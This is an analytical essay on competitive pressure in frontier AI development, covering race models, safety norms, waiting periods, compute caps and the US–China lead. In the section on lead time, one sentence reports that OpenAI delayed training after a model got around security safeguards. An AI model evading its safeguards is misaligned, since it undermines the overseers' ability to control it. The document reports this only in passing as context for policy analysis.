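*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of competitive pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

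A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The safety level depends on the number of teams, n, and on what they know about each other:

- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own: **s = μ / (n × e)**
- If each team knows only its own capability: **s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e)**
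- If every team knows every capability, the winner chooses: **s = its lead over the second team / e**

Any result above 1 counts as 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Extra teams increase the danger because the best two are usually closer together, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows its lead is small has to take more risk to stay ahead. Less enmity greatly reduces the danger. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster, two teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would take no risk.

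In the model, a norm can reduce risk even when only the leader follows it. Suppose e is 1, everyone knows every capability, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of its only rival. If both race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the leader follows a norm that requires complete safety, it loses to the rival, which can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20%.

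If two equally capable rivals are outside the norm, however, each cuts precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any. The risk then rises to 100%, higher than if the leader had raced. A norm that covers only the leader can therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how many close competitors remain outside it.

These results depend on a very simple model of a race, in which each team chooses once, nobody copies anyone else's work, no regulator punishes carelessness, and precautions always slow a team down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts the last assumption, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If careful work prevents such setbacks, a developer may lose little by following a norm.

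*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the model's account of pressure. In its laboratory game, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. Playing such a game differs greatly from running an AI company, but the result suggests that members who are behind are the most likely to break a norm.

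### When careful conduct spreads

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied developers who can copy whichever conduct earns more. In their model, two developers at a time race through many rounds towards a large prize. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions. But with probability p, a disaster wipes out their gains, and they earn nothing in any round in which someone exposes them.

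When the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when **p > 1 − 1/s**
- Safe conduct tends to spread through the population when **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, careless conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were careful. Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, the developers as a group gain more by racing. When the prize is far away, safe conduct spreads more easily, and regulators may need to encourage risk-taking.

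Both thresholds concern the danger and the speed advantage, not how many developers comply. But the same payoffs imply an adoption threshold. If developers meet at random, being safe pays better than being unsafe only when the share of safe developers is above:

**share needed = k / (1 − k), where k = (1 − p) × s**

The next table again assumes that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast.

| Chance that unsafe development ends in disaster | Share of developers that must already be safe |
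|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 67% or less | No share is enough |

These chances of disaster are far above the roughly 10% risk of extinction from AI that many experts estimate. At 10%, a developer in this model does better by being unsafe, however many others are careful. A voluntary norm would not sustain itself at any level of coverage, so someone would have to enforce it.

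*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports a more hopeful result. It models the same race on a network in which a few developers have many connections and most have few, and makes some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. When the prize was far away, one well-connected, permanently safe developer in a thousand was usually enough to make all the others safe. When the prize was close, converting a small, well-connected minority still greatly reduced unsafe conduct.

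The 0.1% figure is not a suitable target for coverage. Well-connected developers in these simulations earn more because they take part in more races, and their neighbours copy them because they are successful. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the benefit of the network almost disappeared. There are also only about a dozen frontier developers, not a thousand. The result does support the idea of a race to the top, as long as the leading companies remain commercially successful.

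### Lead time as a limit on slowing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have considerable power over how fast their companies move.

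Since then, companies have slowed down on their own, but not by much. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after a model got around security safeguards. In November, Anthropic put off its next pretraining run until at least January, although no security incident had prompted the delay. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

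A company can slow down without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If outsiders keep their present speed, the first arrival of a dangerous capability anywhere in the world is delayed by:

**delay = the smaller of (the members' own delay, their lead over the nearest outsider)**

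If a company with a three-month lead slows down enough to reach a capability a year late, a rival gets there first and the world gains only three months. If every American company slows down by the same amount, the nearest developer outside the norm is Chinese, and the world gains six to 12 months. Wider coverage therefore gains more time even if the norm doesn't get stricter.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contains a more detailed model with two firms. Each can develop at any speed from zero to the maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. In one possible outcome, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the other firm catches up. The trailing firm never slows down.

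For example, if the leader is six months ahead and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, the leader can pause for six months before the firms are level. In that time, safety research catches up by three months. Both firms then pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research and race if they are, so it matters how early the pacing begins. The firms may also race from the start, and this outcome remains stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

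### How much delay each proposal buys

Most published estimates of the effect of pacing come from the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's figures for Anthropic's training delay and for waiting periods, during which a developer may not use its newest model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days.

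In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for this research. A 15% cap would cut that by about three-quarters and leave more compute for customers and safety research.

| Measure | Who complies | What arrives later | Modelled delay | Uncertainty |
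|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Median; Lifland thinks it is slightly too low |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Anthropic so far | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Median |
| The same | Anthropic so far | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Median |
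| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Frontier companies, if it becomes law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Median of a wide range, on generous assumptions |
| The same | Frontier companies, if it becomes law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Median of a wide range, on generous assumptions |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | AI companies under the cap | Intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Rough estimate |

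The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and use them when the training run starts. A waiting period applies again to each new model, so it slows the process in which better models help build still better ones. This is also why the delay grows from one milestone to the next.

The figures for a 14-day wait assume that the policy stays in place, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. We can also infer little from them about the world as a whole if other companies do not wait. If a rival is less than two weeks behind Anthropic when AI research is about to become fully automated, the wait will let the rival automate it first.

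In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays look larger than Lifland's mainly because superintelligence is a later milestone. In Lifland's estimates, the delay from a 14-day wait grows from two weeks at full automation of AI research to four weeks at automation of white-collar work. Another week or so by the time of superintelligence fits that pattern, as does 126 days for a 60-day wait. Different model settings may also explain part of the gap.

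Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. An older model would slow them down more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that companies might use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

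The cap also weakens as a company's total compute grows. A company that had to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% would be using as much compute on that research as before once its total had grown 4.3 times. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate growth would offset the cut in a little over a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows progress immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

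Outsiders must also be able to check that companies are obeying a cap. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. But companies that can see their rivals keeping their promises have less reason to cut corners, which could make the race safer.

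Amodei hopes pacing will gain a year or two. Of these measures, only the 15% cap comes close to that. A one-year delay would use up most or all of the American lead over China.

### How far America can go without China

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices, including slowing down, can make the risks "very small". Only the last step of his plan involves China, and he wants to keep export controls in the meantime.

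Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small with little international help, though Amodei has not said so explicitly. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to take part.

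Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

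According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends on how long the safety work will take. American companies may be able to do it within their lead, or slightly beyond it, if a year or two is enough, but no purely domestic norm can provide ten years.

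### Whether an American slowdown also slows China

Some critics think any slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model everyone else builds on, and argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, and people downloaded one family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. Testing a model before release and keeping the ability to withdraw it are hard to combine with publishing its weights.

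Leavy's point about open-weight models is strongest as an objection to rules on release. A cap on capabilities research would leave companies with more compute for serving customers, so they would not necessarily lose users. The race to superintelligence is a harder problem, because the cap would shrink the American lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply, as Kokotajlo does, that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. When Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026, it said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

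How much this helps depends on the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying. Suppose China is L months behind, both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and a share d of China's progress is copied. If the United States slows down until China draws level, it gains:

**time gained = L / (1 − d)**

For example, suppose the United States has a nine-month lead and slows to half speed. If China copies nothing, it catches up after 18 months. American companies have made nine months of progress by then, so the slowdown has gained nine months. If half of China's progress comes from copying American companies, China slows to three-quarters speed and catches up after 36 months, and the gain is 18 months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains the same amount of time.

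| Share of Chinese progress that is copied | Gain with a six-month lead | Gain with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Half | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three-quarters | 2 years | 4 years |
| Nine-tenths | 5 years | 10 years |

Amodei's extra year or two is therefore plausible if about half of China's progress comes from copying, a share that Gan's example of a secret violation also implies. The many years Lifland wants would require a share closer to nine-tenths. Nobody has measured the share, and it would probably fall as China caught up and had less left to copy. The United States would also have given up its whole lead by the end.

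Theft could end that lead much sooner. Parrack argues that a lead is largely an illusion if China can erase it overnight by stealing model weights or algorithms. Leading American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. On this view, pacing helps the United States because it gives companies time to improve their security before they build something more valuable to steal.

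Parrack also thinks the few months' lead in research matters less than the American advantage in compute, which is about nine to one. The leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The developer could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and still pull ahead again. Even if both countries' models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend against Chinese attacks.

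This advantage is less secure if China pools its compute, an objection Parrack considers. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents between them, including smuggled chips, almost exactly as many as OpenAI alone. A single Chinese project with all those chips could match the largest American developer. To restore the advantage, American companies would have to pool their compute too, and they may need the government's help to do so under competition law.
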